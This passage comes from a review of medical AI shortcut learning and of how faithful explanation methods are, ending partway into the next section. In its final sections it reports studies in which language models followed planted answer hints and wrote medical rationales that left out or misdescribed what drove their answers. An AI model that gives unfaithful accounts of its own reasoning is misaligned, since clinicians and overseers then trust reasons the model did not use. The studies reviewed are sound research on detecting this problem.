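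*Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation*, which covers 14 kinds of soft-tissue tumour, concludes that some leading models rely more on biology than on stains and scanners. Even the best models it tested were 6% to 10% less accurate on slides stained at several other institutions. Adding a small number of such slides to the classifier's training set removed much of the loss. A hospital with labelled slides could do this itself without knowing exactly what made its slides different.

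There is less evidence about large radiology models. In *Look What the Probes Dragged In!*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) studied MedCLIP, a model pretrained on chest X-rays and medical text. They looked at chest drains and scanner types rather than hospitals. They trained simple classifiers on MedCLIP's internal representations to detect collapsed lungs in the NIH images. The AUC was 0.840 for images with drains and 0.812 for those without, a much smaller gap than Oakden-Rayner and colleagues had found (0.94 and 0.77).

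Pedersen and colleagues still see signs of a shortcut. Among patients without a collapsed lung, the classifier's outputs in its later layers were more confident when a drain was present. However, software had assigned these patients' drain labels, and when the researchers looked at five of the images, they found drains in three labelled "no drain". The results for scanners are also hard to interpret, because only four test images from one scanner type showed a collapsed lung. The study gives reason to keep checking whether such models rely on drains, but it does not show that MedCLIP depends on them as heavily as the older network did.

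### Removing a known shortcut

If developers know what the shortcut is, they can often weaken it a great deal. Rebalancing the data is the simplest way. Another is to divide the network's internal numbers into one part for the disease and one for the unwanted feature, and to add a penalty during training whenever the two parts are statistically related:

total penalty = classification error + λ × D(z₁, z₂)

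Here z₁ and z₂ are the two parts, D measures how strongly they depend on each other, and λ sets how heavily the model is penalized for that dependence.

The penalty's effect depends on the measure used for D. In the pleural effusion experiment, the uncorrected network had an AUC of 0.46 on reversed images. A penalty based on mutual information raised it to 0.85, while distance correlation and maximum mean discrepancy reached only 0.49 by themselves. Distance correlation also reached 0.85 when Müller and Berens combined it with rebalancing, but rebalancing alone reached 0.84.

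These experiments involve unusually strong links. When Müller and Berens varied the strength of the link in a test with handwritten digits, the methods helped substantially only when the link held in more than 85% of cases. A weaker link in a real hospital's data might do less damage, so removing it might make less difference.

Real data can contain several shortcuts at once. In *MIMM-X*, Fay, Reguigui and colleagues (2025) trained networks to tell from a brain scan whether a person was under 51 or over 57. In the training scans, age group was strongly linked both to sex and to which of two research projects had supplied the scan. An ordinary network was right 96.3% of the time when the test scans had the same links and 27.2% when the links were reversed. An older method designed to remove one shortcut did not solve the problem. The new method, MIMM-X, scored 84.2% with the same links and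 82.8% with reversed links, and rebalancing scored 91.8% and 81.9%.

A developer who used only the ordinary test would have chosen the untreated network, because it scored highest, at 96.3%. Removing a shortcut can make a classifier look worse on data where the shortcut still works.

The methods were less successful on chest X-rays linked to both sex and age. When the links were reversed, MIMM-X fell sharply, from 86.3% to 70.4%, though it still did far better than the ordinary network, which scored 42.6%. Rebalancing reached 70.3%.

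Developers can also adjust a foundation model before anyone builds a classifier on it. In *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues (2026) gave ten pathology models further training to make them less sensitive to differences in stains and scanners. The models' average score on a revised robustness index, which runs from 0 to 1, rose from 0.72 to 0.87. Overall performance on three sets of other pathology tasks also improved.

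Phikon-v2 changed the most visibly. Before the extra training, its lists of numbers for the lymph-node slides grouped by medical centre, with no relation to whether the tissue contained cancer. Afterwards they grouped largely by cancer and no longer by centre, even though none of the five centres had supplied images for the extra training. But an older version, Phikon, reached only 0.24 on the same slides. The researchers work for Waiv, a company that develops such models. A model can also have a good average index and still fail on some patches.

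Most of these methods need someone to name the unwanted feature in advance and label it in the training images. Fay and colleagues list this as a limitation of MIMM-X, and the margin proposed by Grisi and colleagues can measure only recorded differences. Boland and colleagues try to reduce this work by training a "teacher" network on a small, carefully chosen set of images without the shortcut, then using it to guide a second network that learns from the full collection. In many of their tests, the second network did about as well as one trained on clean data. But whoever chooses the small set still has to know what to keep out of it, and at Mount Sinai nobody noticed the inverted colours until a network had separated the two departments perfectly.

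## Faithfulness: whether explanation methods reveal the signal a model uses

The argument that explanations let doctors check a model assumes that the reason a doctor sees is the one the model used. This is true of a readable score, because its points are the calculation. With a black box, the heat map or list of factors comes from a second calculation, which can misrepresent the first. How far a doctor can trust the explanation depends partly on how that second calculation works.

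### Heat maps

Many heat maps start from the gradient, which is how much the output would change if a pixel became slightly brighter. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) illustrates it with a two-input model, S = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. The gradient consists of the two weights, so it explains this model completely.

In a deep network, the gradient differs from one image to the next and describes only tiny changes. If the output is already close to 1, making a white patch slightly fainter may barely lower it. The patch then has a gradient near zero, even though the output might collapse without it. A method called integrated gradients tries to avoid this problem by starting from a baseline image x′, such as a black one, and adding up the gradients on the way to the real image x:

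IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂S(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

The values for all pixels add up to the difference between the two images' outputs. They also depend on which baseline the developer chose.

Grad-CAM, a popular method in medical imaging, uses larger units than pixels. The last convolutional layer of an image network produces hundreds of small grids, each with high values where the network has detected a particular pattern. Grad-CAM calculates how much each pattern affects the score S for a diagnosis, then adds up the grids using these effects as weights:

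αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂S/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ

heat map = max(0, Σₖ αₖAᵏ)

Here Aᵏ is the grid for pattern k and Z is its number of cells. The program stretches the result to the size of the X-ray. A grid may have only 7 × 7 cells, which is why Grad-CAM maps tend to look like soft blobs. Adding the grids also merges all the patterns into a single colour scale, so the map no longer shows which of them raised the score.

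### Shapley values

Lists of weighted factors often come from SHAP, a method based on Shapley values. These come from game theory, where they divide a payment fairly among people who earned it together. SHAP divides a model's output among its inputs in the same way. Suppose an invented classifier gives these outputs when a program hides parts of an X-ray:

| What the classifier can see | Output |
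|---|---|
| Neither the word PORTABLE nor the white patch | 0.10 |
| Only the patch | 0.50 |
| Only the word | 0.80 |
| Both | 0.91 |

If the program reveals the word first, the word adds 0.70 and the patch then adds 0.11. If it reveals the patch first, the patch adds 0.40 and the word then adds 0.41. The Shapley value is the average over both orders, which is 0.555 for the word and 0.255 for the patch. These sum to 0.81, the difference between 0.10 and 0.91.

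Averaging over orders helps when one feature can stand in for another. If either the word or the patch alone were enough to produce 0.91, hiding only one would not change the output, and a doctor might conclude that neither mattered. SHAP would give each 0.405.

For n features, the formula is:

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out feature i, and v(S) is the model's output when it has only the features in S. The fraction is the share of all feature orderings in which exactly the features in S come before i.

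A stroke model with 40 inputs has about 550 billion such sets for each input, so programs usually estimate the values from a sample of them or use some other shortcut. The model also can't run on only three inputs, so the program has to fill in the other 37, often with values from other patients. This can create a patient who could not exist, such as an 80-year-old with the weight of a newborn, and the model's output for that patient still counts towards the explanation.

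LIME explains a prediction by fitting a simple model to similar cases. Sonna and Grastien (2026), in *Bridging AI and Clinical Reasoning*, object that LIME and SHAP are both approximations without formal guarantees, and they prefer abductive explanations. An abductive explanation is a minimal set of the patient's features that guarantees the same output whatever values the other features take, so it is faithful by definition. But to judge whether the model reasons as a clinician would, an auditor also needs to know which symptoms are enough for a diagnosis. When no clinician is available, Sonna and Grastien suggest looking for candidate sets of symptoms in the training data, though someone must then check that these make medical sense. Their definitions cover yes-or-no features, which suit a symptom list much better than an X-ray.

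### Counterfactual images

To make a counterfactual image, a program searches for an altered image x′ that makes this sum as small as possible:

distance(x, x′) + λ × error(f(x′), desired answer)

The first part keeps the new image close to the original x, the second pushes the classifier f towards the other answer, and λ sets the balance. Without other constraints, the search often produces faint noise that flips the answer but means nothing to a person. Developers therefore use an image generator to keep the changes realistic.

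*Development and validation of an AI algorithm*, a 2025 study of eye images, used a diffusion model, which makes images by gradually removing noise, and guided each step with the gradients of a disease classifier. The model added lesions to images of healthy retinas while keeping each patient's blood vessels and optic disc recognisable. Experts found the results realistic, which makes them plausible, but a realistic image can still include changes that don't affect the classifier's output, because the diffusion model has learned that they usually occur together with changes that do.

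### How researchers exposed the COVID-19 detectors

Early in the pandemic, several groups reported classifiers that could detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays with high accuracy. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt classifiers of this kind in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*. Their 408 positive images came from scientific papers and other online sources, while all 112,120 negative images came from the NIH Clinical Center. Any consistent difference between the two collections therefore predicted the label perfectly.

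The classifiers did very well on new images from the same collections but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain. If performance is measured from an AUC of 0.5, which is what guessing gives, losing half would take a perfect classifier from 1 to 0.75. Some of the Spanish patients had tested positive without visible signs in their lungs, which could have made them harder to diagnose, but the gap remained when DeGrave and colleagues counted an X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19 on it.

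The researchers made heat maps to find out what the classifiers relied on, using a version of integrated gradients that averages over many baselines. Some maps highlighted the lungs, but others highlighted the diaphragm, the image's edges, arrows drawn on the image or the markers for left and right. Radiologists do not routinely check any of these other features for signs of COVID-19.

The team then trained an image generator to make negative X-rays resemble positive ones, and the reverse. It made the lungs cloudier or clearer, a difference the disease could cause, but it also added or removed markers and changed the edges of the images. These changes alone showed only how the two collections differed, so the researchers gave the altered images to the classifiers, which reliably changed their answers.

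The most convincing evidence came from an experiment in which the researchers swapped the left-right markers between a positive and a negative X-ray. The classifier's odds of COVID-19 fell by a factor of about 280 for the positive image and rose by a factor of about a million for the negative one. Of 1,000 swaps of random patches of the same size, none lowered the positive image's odds by as much, and only four raised the negative image's odds by more. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top corners of a negative image, where shoulders tended to be in the collection of positive images, raised its odds by a factor of about 700.

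These experiments used only a few images, but the effects were very large. The heat maps helped by showing the researchers what to swap. The researchers also had two advantages that a doctor on a ward usually lacks. They knew that the positive and negative images came from different places, and many of the suspicious features were easy to see and lay outside the lungs.

Cruder methods can also reveal that a dataset contains shortcuts. *Challenges of AI driven diagnosis of chest X-rays transmitted through smart phones* (Antony et al., 2023) cites an experiment in which researchers removed the lungs from X-rays before training a COVID-19 classifier. The classifier was about as accurate as one trained only on the lungs. This result is enough reason to distrust the data, but it does not show which feature to remove.

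DeGrave and colleagues also trained classifiers on positive and negative images that were both from the Valencia region. The classifiers did well on new images from the region but badly on images from elsewhere, so collecting data from similar sources had not solved the problem. Some of the shortcuts, such as the patient's position, also worked at new hospitals, so they would inflate a model's score on an external test. DeGrave and colleagues concluded that explainable AI should be a prerequisite for using such models in clinics. Their results support requiring this kind of audit before a model goes into use, but they are weaker support for putting a heat map beside every patient's X-ray, because the researchers needed the swaps to show that the maps were right.

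### Dermatologists and generated images

Heat maps are of little use when a shortcut affects the whole image. In *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, DeGrave, Cai and colleagues found a way to audit classifiers for such features. They studied five systems that distinguish melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from harmless spots that look like it in skin images. An image generator altered each photograph so that the classifier rated melanoma as more or less likely, and dermatologists described what had changed.

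Some of the changes were in the pigment of the spot, which dermatologists also use. Others were in the texture of the surrounding skin or the colour balance of the photograph. Colour balance may depend on the camera and the lighting, and it affects every pixel, so a heat map has no one place to highlight. Nobody had to suspect colour balance beforehand to find it, because the generator could change anything it could draw.

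The method still depends on its generator and its experts. A feature the generator can't reproduce will never appear in the altered images, and dermatologists may have no name for a subtle feature. If the generator both darkens a spot and reddens the skin, someone has to vary the two separately to find out which one the classifier uses. The journal version, *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers by leveraging generative AI* (2023), presents the method as a general framework, and Stanford HAI, a research institute, suggests it could also work in radiology and pathology.

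Google Research's *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* describes a related approach called StylEx. The researchers freeze the classifier before training the generator, so that the training can't change the model they want to explain. They used StylEx on classifiers for eye photographs and chest X-rays, including one that could predict patients' race from an X-ray.

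### Heat maps that barely change when the model does

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues proposed a test for heat maps. They replaced a trained image network's parameters with random numbers, one layer after another, starting with the layer nearest the output. This destroyed what the network had learned, so a map that explains the network should change a great deal.

The maps from the plain gradient and Grad-CAM changed when the researchers randomised the network. Those from Guided Backprop, a variant of the gradient that discards negative values on the way back through the network, did not change however much of the network the researchers randomised. Neither did those from Guided Grad-CAM, which combines Guided Backprop with Grad-CAM. Both methods' maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines in a picture without using a trained model.

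When the network's top layers were randomised, integrated gradients produced a map with scrambled values for which pixels counted for or against the answer, but a human viewer would still see a similar map. The method multiplies each gradient by the pixel's difference from the baseline, which preserves the outline of whatever is in the picture, so a bird was still recognisable after several parts of the network had been randomised.

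In a second test, the researchers shuffled the labels before training, so the network could only memorise which label went with which training image. It reached over 95% accuracy on those images and did no better than guessing on new ones. For a handwritten zero, the Guided Backprop map still highlighted most of the digit. Someone who saw only that map might have thought the network had learned what a zero looks like.

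In medicine, this means a map could neatly outline the ribs and lungs for a classifier that has not learned to detect pneumonia. But the results do not carry over exactly to other kinds of image. *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (2020) repeated the parameter test with X-rays of collapsed lungs and pneumonia. A method passed if its maps before and after randomisation were less alike than its maps of two random patients. Grad-CAM passed again, but this time so did Guided Backprop and Guided Grad-CAM. *Don't Get Me Wrong* (2022) cites later work by Yona and Greenfeld showing that the outcome of such tests depends on the data.

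A developer should therefore run the test on the model and images in question instead of relying on a list of approved methods. Passing the test is only a minimum requirement, because a map can change completely when the model's parameters change and still highlight the wrong part of the image.

### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

The COVID-19 researchers suspected a shortcut before they made any maps. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, asked what happens when the auditor doesn't suspect one. They trained models with shortcuts they had planted, so they knew what an explanation should reveal. One model estimated a child's developmental stage from a hand X-ray, and all its training images of children before puberty had a particular hospital's tag. For other models, the shortcut was a striped pattern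 or a blurred background.

The researchers confirmed that each model relied on its shortcut by adding the shortcut to images that the model had placed in other classes. They counted a model as relying on the shortcut if it reassigned more than 85% of these images to the class linked to the shortcut. The normal models used for comparison reassigned fewer than 10%.

Heat maps could reveal the tag and the stripes when the researchers knew which shortcut to look for and used images that contained it. The maps were less effective for the blurred background. On images without the shortcut, they did not conclusively distinguish the faulty model from the normal one. A heat map can't highlight a tag that isn't there, so an auditor would have to come across images with the tag and realise that they mattered.

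The maps also sometimes highlighted a tag even when a normal model did not rely on it. A doctor who trusted such a map could reject a sound result.

The same paper reports an experiment with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. They rated on a five-point scale whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier. Some saw only its predictions, while others also saw one of three kinds of explanation: heat maps, the training images that had most influenced the prediction, or concept scores. A concept score measures how much the output depends on a concept the user defines with example images, such as "hospital tag".

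Only the concept scores helped participants detect the shortcut, and only when the shortcut was visible and the researchers had warned them about it. Radiologists looking at X-rays might do better than these participants did with dogs, since they know what a lung should look like. But they would have less time, and no one would have told them they were testing the model.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues, more optimistically, that some post hoc explanations may reveal unknown shortcuts. Researchers can use its score to compare very different kinds of explanation on this task. The evaluation compares explanations of a model that has a shortcut with explanations of one that does not. Even a good score therefore has limited practical meaning, because a hospital that has bought a single classifier has no shortcut-free version to compare it with.

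### Why the right place can be the wrong reason

Radiologists often judge a heat map by whether it covers the disease. Saporta, Gui and colleagues measured this for seven methods in *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*. They calculated how much each map overlapped with radiologists' outlines of ten kinds of finding on chest X-rays, and whether its hottest point fell inside the outlines. They also had other radiologists mark the same images to see how well people agree.

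Saporta and colleagues found that Grad-CAM generally located findings better than the other methods but clearly worse than the radiologists. The gap was largest for findings that were small or had complicated shapes. Grad-CAM did better when the model was more confident.

Overlap may be poor because the map misrepresents a model that did use the disease, or because the model used something else and the map shows this correctly. Good overlap is also ambiguous. Overlap measures how closely a map matches what a radiologist believes, so it tests the map's plausibility rather than its faithfulness.

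Doctors put a chest drain into the side where the lung has collapsed, so the tube and the collapse can lie in the same part of the X-ray. A map that highlights this area is consistent with a model that detects the collapse or one that detects the tube. To tell which one the model detects, an auditor could erase the tube from the X-ray, leave the lung as it was, and see whether the output changed.

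*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), by Duke University computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, shows two heat maps of a network's evidence for classifying a photograph of a husky. One map shows the evidence that it is a husky and the other shows the evidence that it is a flute, yet the two look almost the same.

### Rudin's alternative

Rudin argues that an explanation of a black box must be wrong some of the time. If it matched the model in every case, it would be equivalent to the model, and nobody would need the black box. An explanation that matched in 90% of cases would be wrong about one patient in ten, and a doctor wouldn't know which ones. She concludes that developers should instead build models that serve as their own explanations. She also disputes that such models are usually less accurate when the inputs are meaningful, such as age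 and blood pressure.

Her argument is strong for risk scores, and the additive pneumonia model that Caruana's team built supports it, since that model was readable and no less accurate than a black box. One weakness of the argument is that an imperfect explanation can still be useful to a developer who then tests it. For example, the COVID-19 researchers' marker swap would have worked even if some of their heat maps had been wrong.

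Images are harder, because no one could understand a formula with 50,000 pixel weights, even if they could inspect every weight. Rudin and others have therefore developed prototype models, which compare parts of a new image with parts of stored ones. Her group built one for mammograms that compares the edge of a breast lesion with the edges of earlier lesions, which radiologists had classified as, for example, smooth or spiky. The model estimates the cancer risk from these comparisons.

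A radiologist can check whether two edges look alike to her, but she can't see why the model scored them as alike, because a deep network calculates the similarity from its internal numbers. In the pathology models that de Jong and colleagues tested, slides often had similar numbers because they came from the same hospital. A prototype model built on such numbers could match two lesions because of the scanner. Its explanation would correctly identify the stored image it used, but would wrongly present the match as a medical resemblance.

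### Comparing heat maps across many patients

Some newer methods look for shortcuts across a whole collection instead of one image at a time. Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, present one called OSCAR. Suppose an auditor suspects that a classifier for fluid around the lungs relies on the patient's sex. OSCAR compares three models:

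- the classifier under audit
- a model that predicts sex from the same kind of X-ray
- a classifier for the disease, trained on data in which the disease is about equally common in men and women

For each model, a program divides the heat maps into regions and ranks the regions by their typical importance across all test images. If the audited classifier's ranking resembles the sex model's in ways the balanced classifier's does not, the audited classifier is probably using the patient's sex. The program can then show which regions contributed most.

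Achara and colleagues tested OSCAR on chest X-rays, brain scans and photographs of celebrities. Its measures varied with the strength of the link in the training data and could distinguish a shortcut in one place from one spread over the image. When the researchers reduced the influence of the suspicious regions, the differences in accuracy between groups shrank.

OSCAR can work when people can't see the feature, such as a patient's sex on a brain scan. But the auditor must already suspect an attribute, have a record of it for each patient, and have enough balanced data to train the comparison model. At Mount Sinai, where one department's images were stored with inverted colours, OSCAR could have tested for the department only if someone had thought to record it. OSCAR also builds on heat maps, so it can repeat their errors.

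### Attention to text in the corner

*Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (Muhumuza and Kalenzi, 2026) examines the inside of the network itself. The vision transformer in the study cuts an image into 196 squares, and its 144 attention heads control how much information passes between them. The researchers searched for heads that concentrated on very few squares and found one that stood out. On one X-ray, it gave 34.6% of its attention to a single square with text in the corner. If it had divided its attention equally, each square would have received about 0.5%.

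This attention head gave more weight to the top left corner than to the centre in 123 of 200 chest X-rays of COVID-19 patients. When the researchers replaced the corner with realistic tissue texture, the head's attention to the lungs rose by about half in those 123 images and stayed the same in the others. The head therefore seems to respond to text in the corner. Two related networks had similar heads.

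It is much less clear that any diagnosis depended on the text. When the researchers switched off the head in a network trained to diagnose chest X-rays, the diagnosis changed in 10 of 200 images. It changed in 4.9% of the images where the head had favoured the corner and 5.2% of those where it had not. Switching off three suspicious heads together changed the diagnosis in 9.8% and 11.7% of images, respectively.

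Muhumuza and Kalenzi conclude that other parts of the network must also carry the signal from the text. That is possible, for the same reason that hiding one of two interchangeable features changes nothing, but the results fit equally well with a head that responds to text without affecting the diagnosis. The researchers first found this head in a network trained only on ordinary photographs, which could not have taught it a link between hospital labels and disease. Erasing the text and checking whether the diagnosis changes would be a more direct test, like the marker swap in the COVID-19 study.

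Researchers can search for unusually concentrated heads without any prior suspicion, but to decide that a head was a problem, they had to know that the text usually sits in the top left corner and has no medical value.

### Features inside the network

A sparse autoencoder is a neural network meant to turn another network's internal numbers into features that people can recognise. It learns to rebuild each list of numbers from a few features in a very large set. Because only a few features can be active at once, many of them come to represent one recognisable thing, such as a tube or the border of the image.

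In November 2026, Fel, Kowal and colleagues at the company Goodfire used this method to look for the chest drain shortcut (*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*). They started with a model pretrained on chest X-rays and selected 1,152 X-rays in which every patient with a collapsed lung had a drain and nobody else did. Their autoencoder had 12,288 features, of which 64 could be active at a time. They kept the 120 features that best separated the two groups of patients.

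They then had a language model, Claude Opus 5.5, describe each feature and score from 0 to 10 how likely it was to be spurious. Claude had no labels for drains. When the prompt asked about spurious features in general, Claude gave high scores to features for drains, heart monitor leads, the edges of the image, and printed text such as "portable". The researchers used the 38 features that scored 8 or more to work out what the classifier should ignore, and added a penalty during training for relying on it.

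The test patients fell into four groups, according to whether they had a collapsed lung and whether they had a drain. Accuracy in the worst group was 33.3% with ordinary training and 56.0% with training on balanced data. Several versions of the new method did as well as balanced training or better. These figures are low, since guessing would give about 50%. Each group had only 25 patients, so one patient changes a group's accuracy by four percentage points.

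The language model found the drains without being told which patients had them, which is an advance on methods that need to be told what the shortcut is. But the correction still relied indirectly on drain labels. The researchers worked out what to penalise using 600 images, with equal numbers of patients with and without drains, and chose the method's settings on validation patients whose drain labels they knew. A hospital that didn't know what the shortcut was couldn't prepare either set.

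The language model's scores also measure plausibility. It can score a tube or a printed word as a bad reason, but it might describe a scanner's effect on the lungs in medical terms. It might also give a low score to a real sign of disease that medicine has not yet discovered, as many stomach specialists once rejected the idea that bacteria cause ulcers.

### Finding the exceptions

Once developers have found a shortcut, explanations can help them remove it. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, compared several correction methods with little data and very strong shortcuts. Methods that use explanations generally did better than those that don't. The most consistent method generates counterfactual images and adds them to the training data, so the classifier is also trained on cases in which the shortcut and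 the disease don't occur together.

It was also the only method in the comparison that did not need labels showing which images contain the shortcut. Delzer and Bender tried to produce these labels automatically with SpRAy, a program that sorts heat maps into groups. Earlier researchers had used it to discover that a classifier recognised horses by a copyright notice in the corner of the photographs. If one group of maps highlights the horse and another highlights the notice, a person can see the difference quickly. SpRAy worked less well when the features were complex or very few images broke the pattern.

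A developer also needs those few images to choose between corrected models. If almost every patient with a collapsed lung has a drain, the validation set may contain only two or three who don't, and a corrected model could classify all of them correctly by luck. Delzer and Bender found that this shortage made selecting a model or adjusting its settings unreliable, even with methods that could in principle remove the shortcut.

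## Reasons written by language models

A doctor looking at a heat map has to work out what the coloured area means medically, whereas a language model writes its reasons in ordinary medical prose. Those reasons may not describe how the model reached its diagnosis, even though the same network produces both. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, examined 1,000 papers on step-by-step reasoning from 2024 and 2025. Of the 35 medical papers, 14 used methods or made safety arguments that would fail if the written reasoning did not reflect how the model reached its output.

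### Before and after the answer

A language model produces text one word or part of a word at a time. It computes each one from all the text so far, including the question and the words it has already produced.

Before a language model gives an answer, such as "pneumonia", it may write text that works towards the answer step by step, called a chain of thought. This text can influence the answer because the model takes it in as input. A justification written after the answer can't have influenced it, though it may still describe correctly how the model got there. Reasoning models, which companies train to write a long chain of thought first, usually follow it with a shorter reply that contains the answer and some reasons for it.

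The text a language model writes is not guaranteed to describe the calculation that produced its answer. The answer alone doesn't show what led to it. Even a chain of thought that influences the answer may leave out other influences, because the network also has the question as input and most of its calculation never appears as words.

Barez and colleagues give an example from research on the internal workings of Claude 3.5 Haiku, an older Anthropic model. To add 36 and 59, the model combined ordinary addition with a kind of lookup table for sums such as "something near 36 plus something near 60". When the researchers asked how it had found the answer, it described the method taught in school, adding the digits and carrying the one. This explanation was plausible but left out part of what the model had done.

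### Changing a detail and reading the reasons

Researchers can test a written rationale much as they test a heat map, by changing something in the input and seeing whether the answer changes. If it does, they check whether the rationale mentions what they changed.

Suppose the note for the invented woman with the white patch on her X-ray reads: "Age 70. Fever and cough for three days. White patch at base of right lung. Left calf swollen. Night doctor's impression: pneumonia." The model answers "pneumonia". A researcher then changes only the night doctor's impression, to "clot in the lung", and the model answers "clot in the lung". If this happens reliably, the change in the night doctor's impression is causing the change in the answer.

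A faithful rationale would read: "The findings fit either pneumonia or a clot. I favour a clot because the night doctor did." An unfaithful one might read: "The swollen calf suggests a clot in the leg, which can travel to the lung. Such a clot can also cause fever, cough and a white patch." The unfaithful rationale is medically sound, but all of it was just as true when the model answered "pneumonia", so it doesn't explain why the answer changed.

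A colleague's opinion is reasonable evidence, so the model may have been right to use it. But a doctor who reads the unfaithful rationale will mistake the model's answer for an independent second opinion and count the night doctor's view twice.

Turpin and colleagues ran an influential early test of this kind in 2023. According to Barez and colleagues, Turpin's team arranged multiple-choice questions so that the correct option was always in the same position, such as B. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose that position even when it was wrong, and accuracy fell by as much as 36%. The models' explanations never mentioned the pattern.

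In 2025 Anthropic tested two reasoning models by inserting hints into questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) used the same six types of hint on 12 reasoning models that anyone can download. The rates ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, so low rates are not inevitable. The highest rate belonged to DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, a newer model from the makers of DeepSeek-R1.

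Young also searched the chains of thought and the final replies separately for keywords, and found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but 28.6% of the replies. The lower figure matters more to a doctor who reads only the reply. But keyword counts are crude, and Young notes that three ways of classifying the same cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

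Zaman and Srivastava (2025) object in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that these tests mistake incomplete explanations for unfaithful ones. Any short text leaves out some of what influenced the answer. They generated many responses to each question and counted how often at least one mentioned the hint. When the hint was a Stanford professor's supposed opinion, one small model mentioned it at least once in 16 attempts almost 90% of the time, but two others did so less than 50% of the time. Responses seldom mentioned hints hidden in the formatting, however many the researchers generated.

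Their objection is fair, because a rationale can omit one influence and still be right about the rest. But a doctor usually reads only one response, and the omitted influence may be the one she would have objected to.

### Hints and deleted findings in medical questions

*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) tested ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 100 questions from MedQA, which are in the style of the US medical licensing exam. The pattern that had misled models in 2023 hardly affected these three, which wrongly chose option B only 1% or 2% of the time.

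Explicit hints had a much larger effect. When the researchers added a wrong hint, such as "Hint: The correct answer is option B", ChatGPT chose the hinted option in 74% of cases, Claude in 80% and Gemini in 85%. Claude mentioned the hint about half the time, and the other two almost never did. The explanations usually gave medical reasons instead. This is more worrying than the models following the hint, which is not very surprising because the hint appears to come from someone who knows the answer.

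The researchers also asked each model for up to five reasoning steps, each with a quotation from the question. They then blacked out one quoted passage at a time and asked the question again. This changed the answer only about 10% of the time. Afolabi and colleagues take this as a sign that the models often make up reasons after choosing an answer, though they say it is not definitive proof.

*Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi, 2026) ran a similar test with 150 MedQA questions and six models: GPT-4o-mini, GLM-4.7-Flash, MiniMax-M2.5, a smaller version of DeepSeek-R1, and two medical models, MedGemma-27B and OpenBioLLM-8B. Each model named the clinical concepts behind its answer, and the researchers removed them from the question one by one. The answer changed in 23.3% of cases.

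These low figures are partly to be expected from good diagnosis. If five findings point to the same disease, deleting one should not change the answer. In one of Bolla and colleagues' cases, a newborn has a cleft palate, a small jaw and a heart defect. GPT-4o-mini attributed these to DiGeorge syndrome, a genetic disorder, and so answered that tests would show low parathyroid hormone. Removing the heart defect changed the answer, but removing the facial features did not. Bolla and colleagues conclude that the model had cited the facial features without using them. But a paediatrician might also cite the cleft palate as support and still suspect the syndrome without it.

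Overlapping evidence may also explain their most surprising result, that deletions changed 40% of wrong answers but only 21% of correct ones. When several findings point to the same answer, the question is easier to get right, and deleting one finding is less likely to change the answer.

Some of the changes were probably due to instability in the model's answers. Bolla and colleagues also had GPT-4o-mini reword the questions while keeping all the clinical details. According to their published figures, rewording changed the answer about 22% of the time on average, almost as often as removing a cited concept. Whether an answer changes is only weak evidence of whether the model relied on the removed concept.

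### Reasoning about the old question

In *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) checked whether the reasoning text reflects a changed detail at all. They altered the patient's age or sex, changed "mild" to "severe", or changed "reports fever" to "does not report fever". In one case, they changed a question about preventing acute mountain sickness to one about chronic mountain sickness. Llama-3.1-8B still reasoned about the acute form and chose the same drug.

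The researchers had the reasoning text of 11 models. In 72.9% of cases, the answer stayed the same and the reasoning did not reflect the change to the question. This figure came from searching the text for the new words, which could miss a paraphrase, so the researchers also had a language model judge the meaning. That gave a rate of 74.3%. Two clinicians reviewed 197 altered questions and almost always found the original answer still defensible, but a doctor who had just learned that the patient had no fever would expect the reasoning to take account of it.

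They also cut the chains of thought short, deleted steps and replaced important words. These changes barely affected accuracy for most models, and asking for step-by-step reasoning generally did not make answers more accurate. Xu and colleagues call such text "decorative", meaning that it doesn't determine the answer. This is a weaker criticism than calling the text unfaithful, which would mean that it misdescribes what did determine the answer.

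Most of the models were small, with 7 to 14 billion parameters. For the three commercial models, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, the researchers had stored only the answers after each change, so they couldn't check whether the reasoning reflected the change.

Exam questions may also understate how much the reasoning text matters. Barez and colleagues discuss evidence that models depend on it more when a task is too hard to solve without writing out intermediate steps. A leading model can often answer a licensing question directly, but it may need the text for a difficult case with dozens of test results. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), a review from October, still calls faithfulness the clearest gap in tests of clinical reasoning. It names the Afolabi study as the closest attempt to fill this gap, but notes that the study is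 small and uses only multiple-choice questions.

### When the right option disappears

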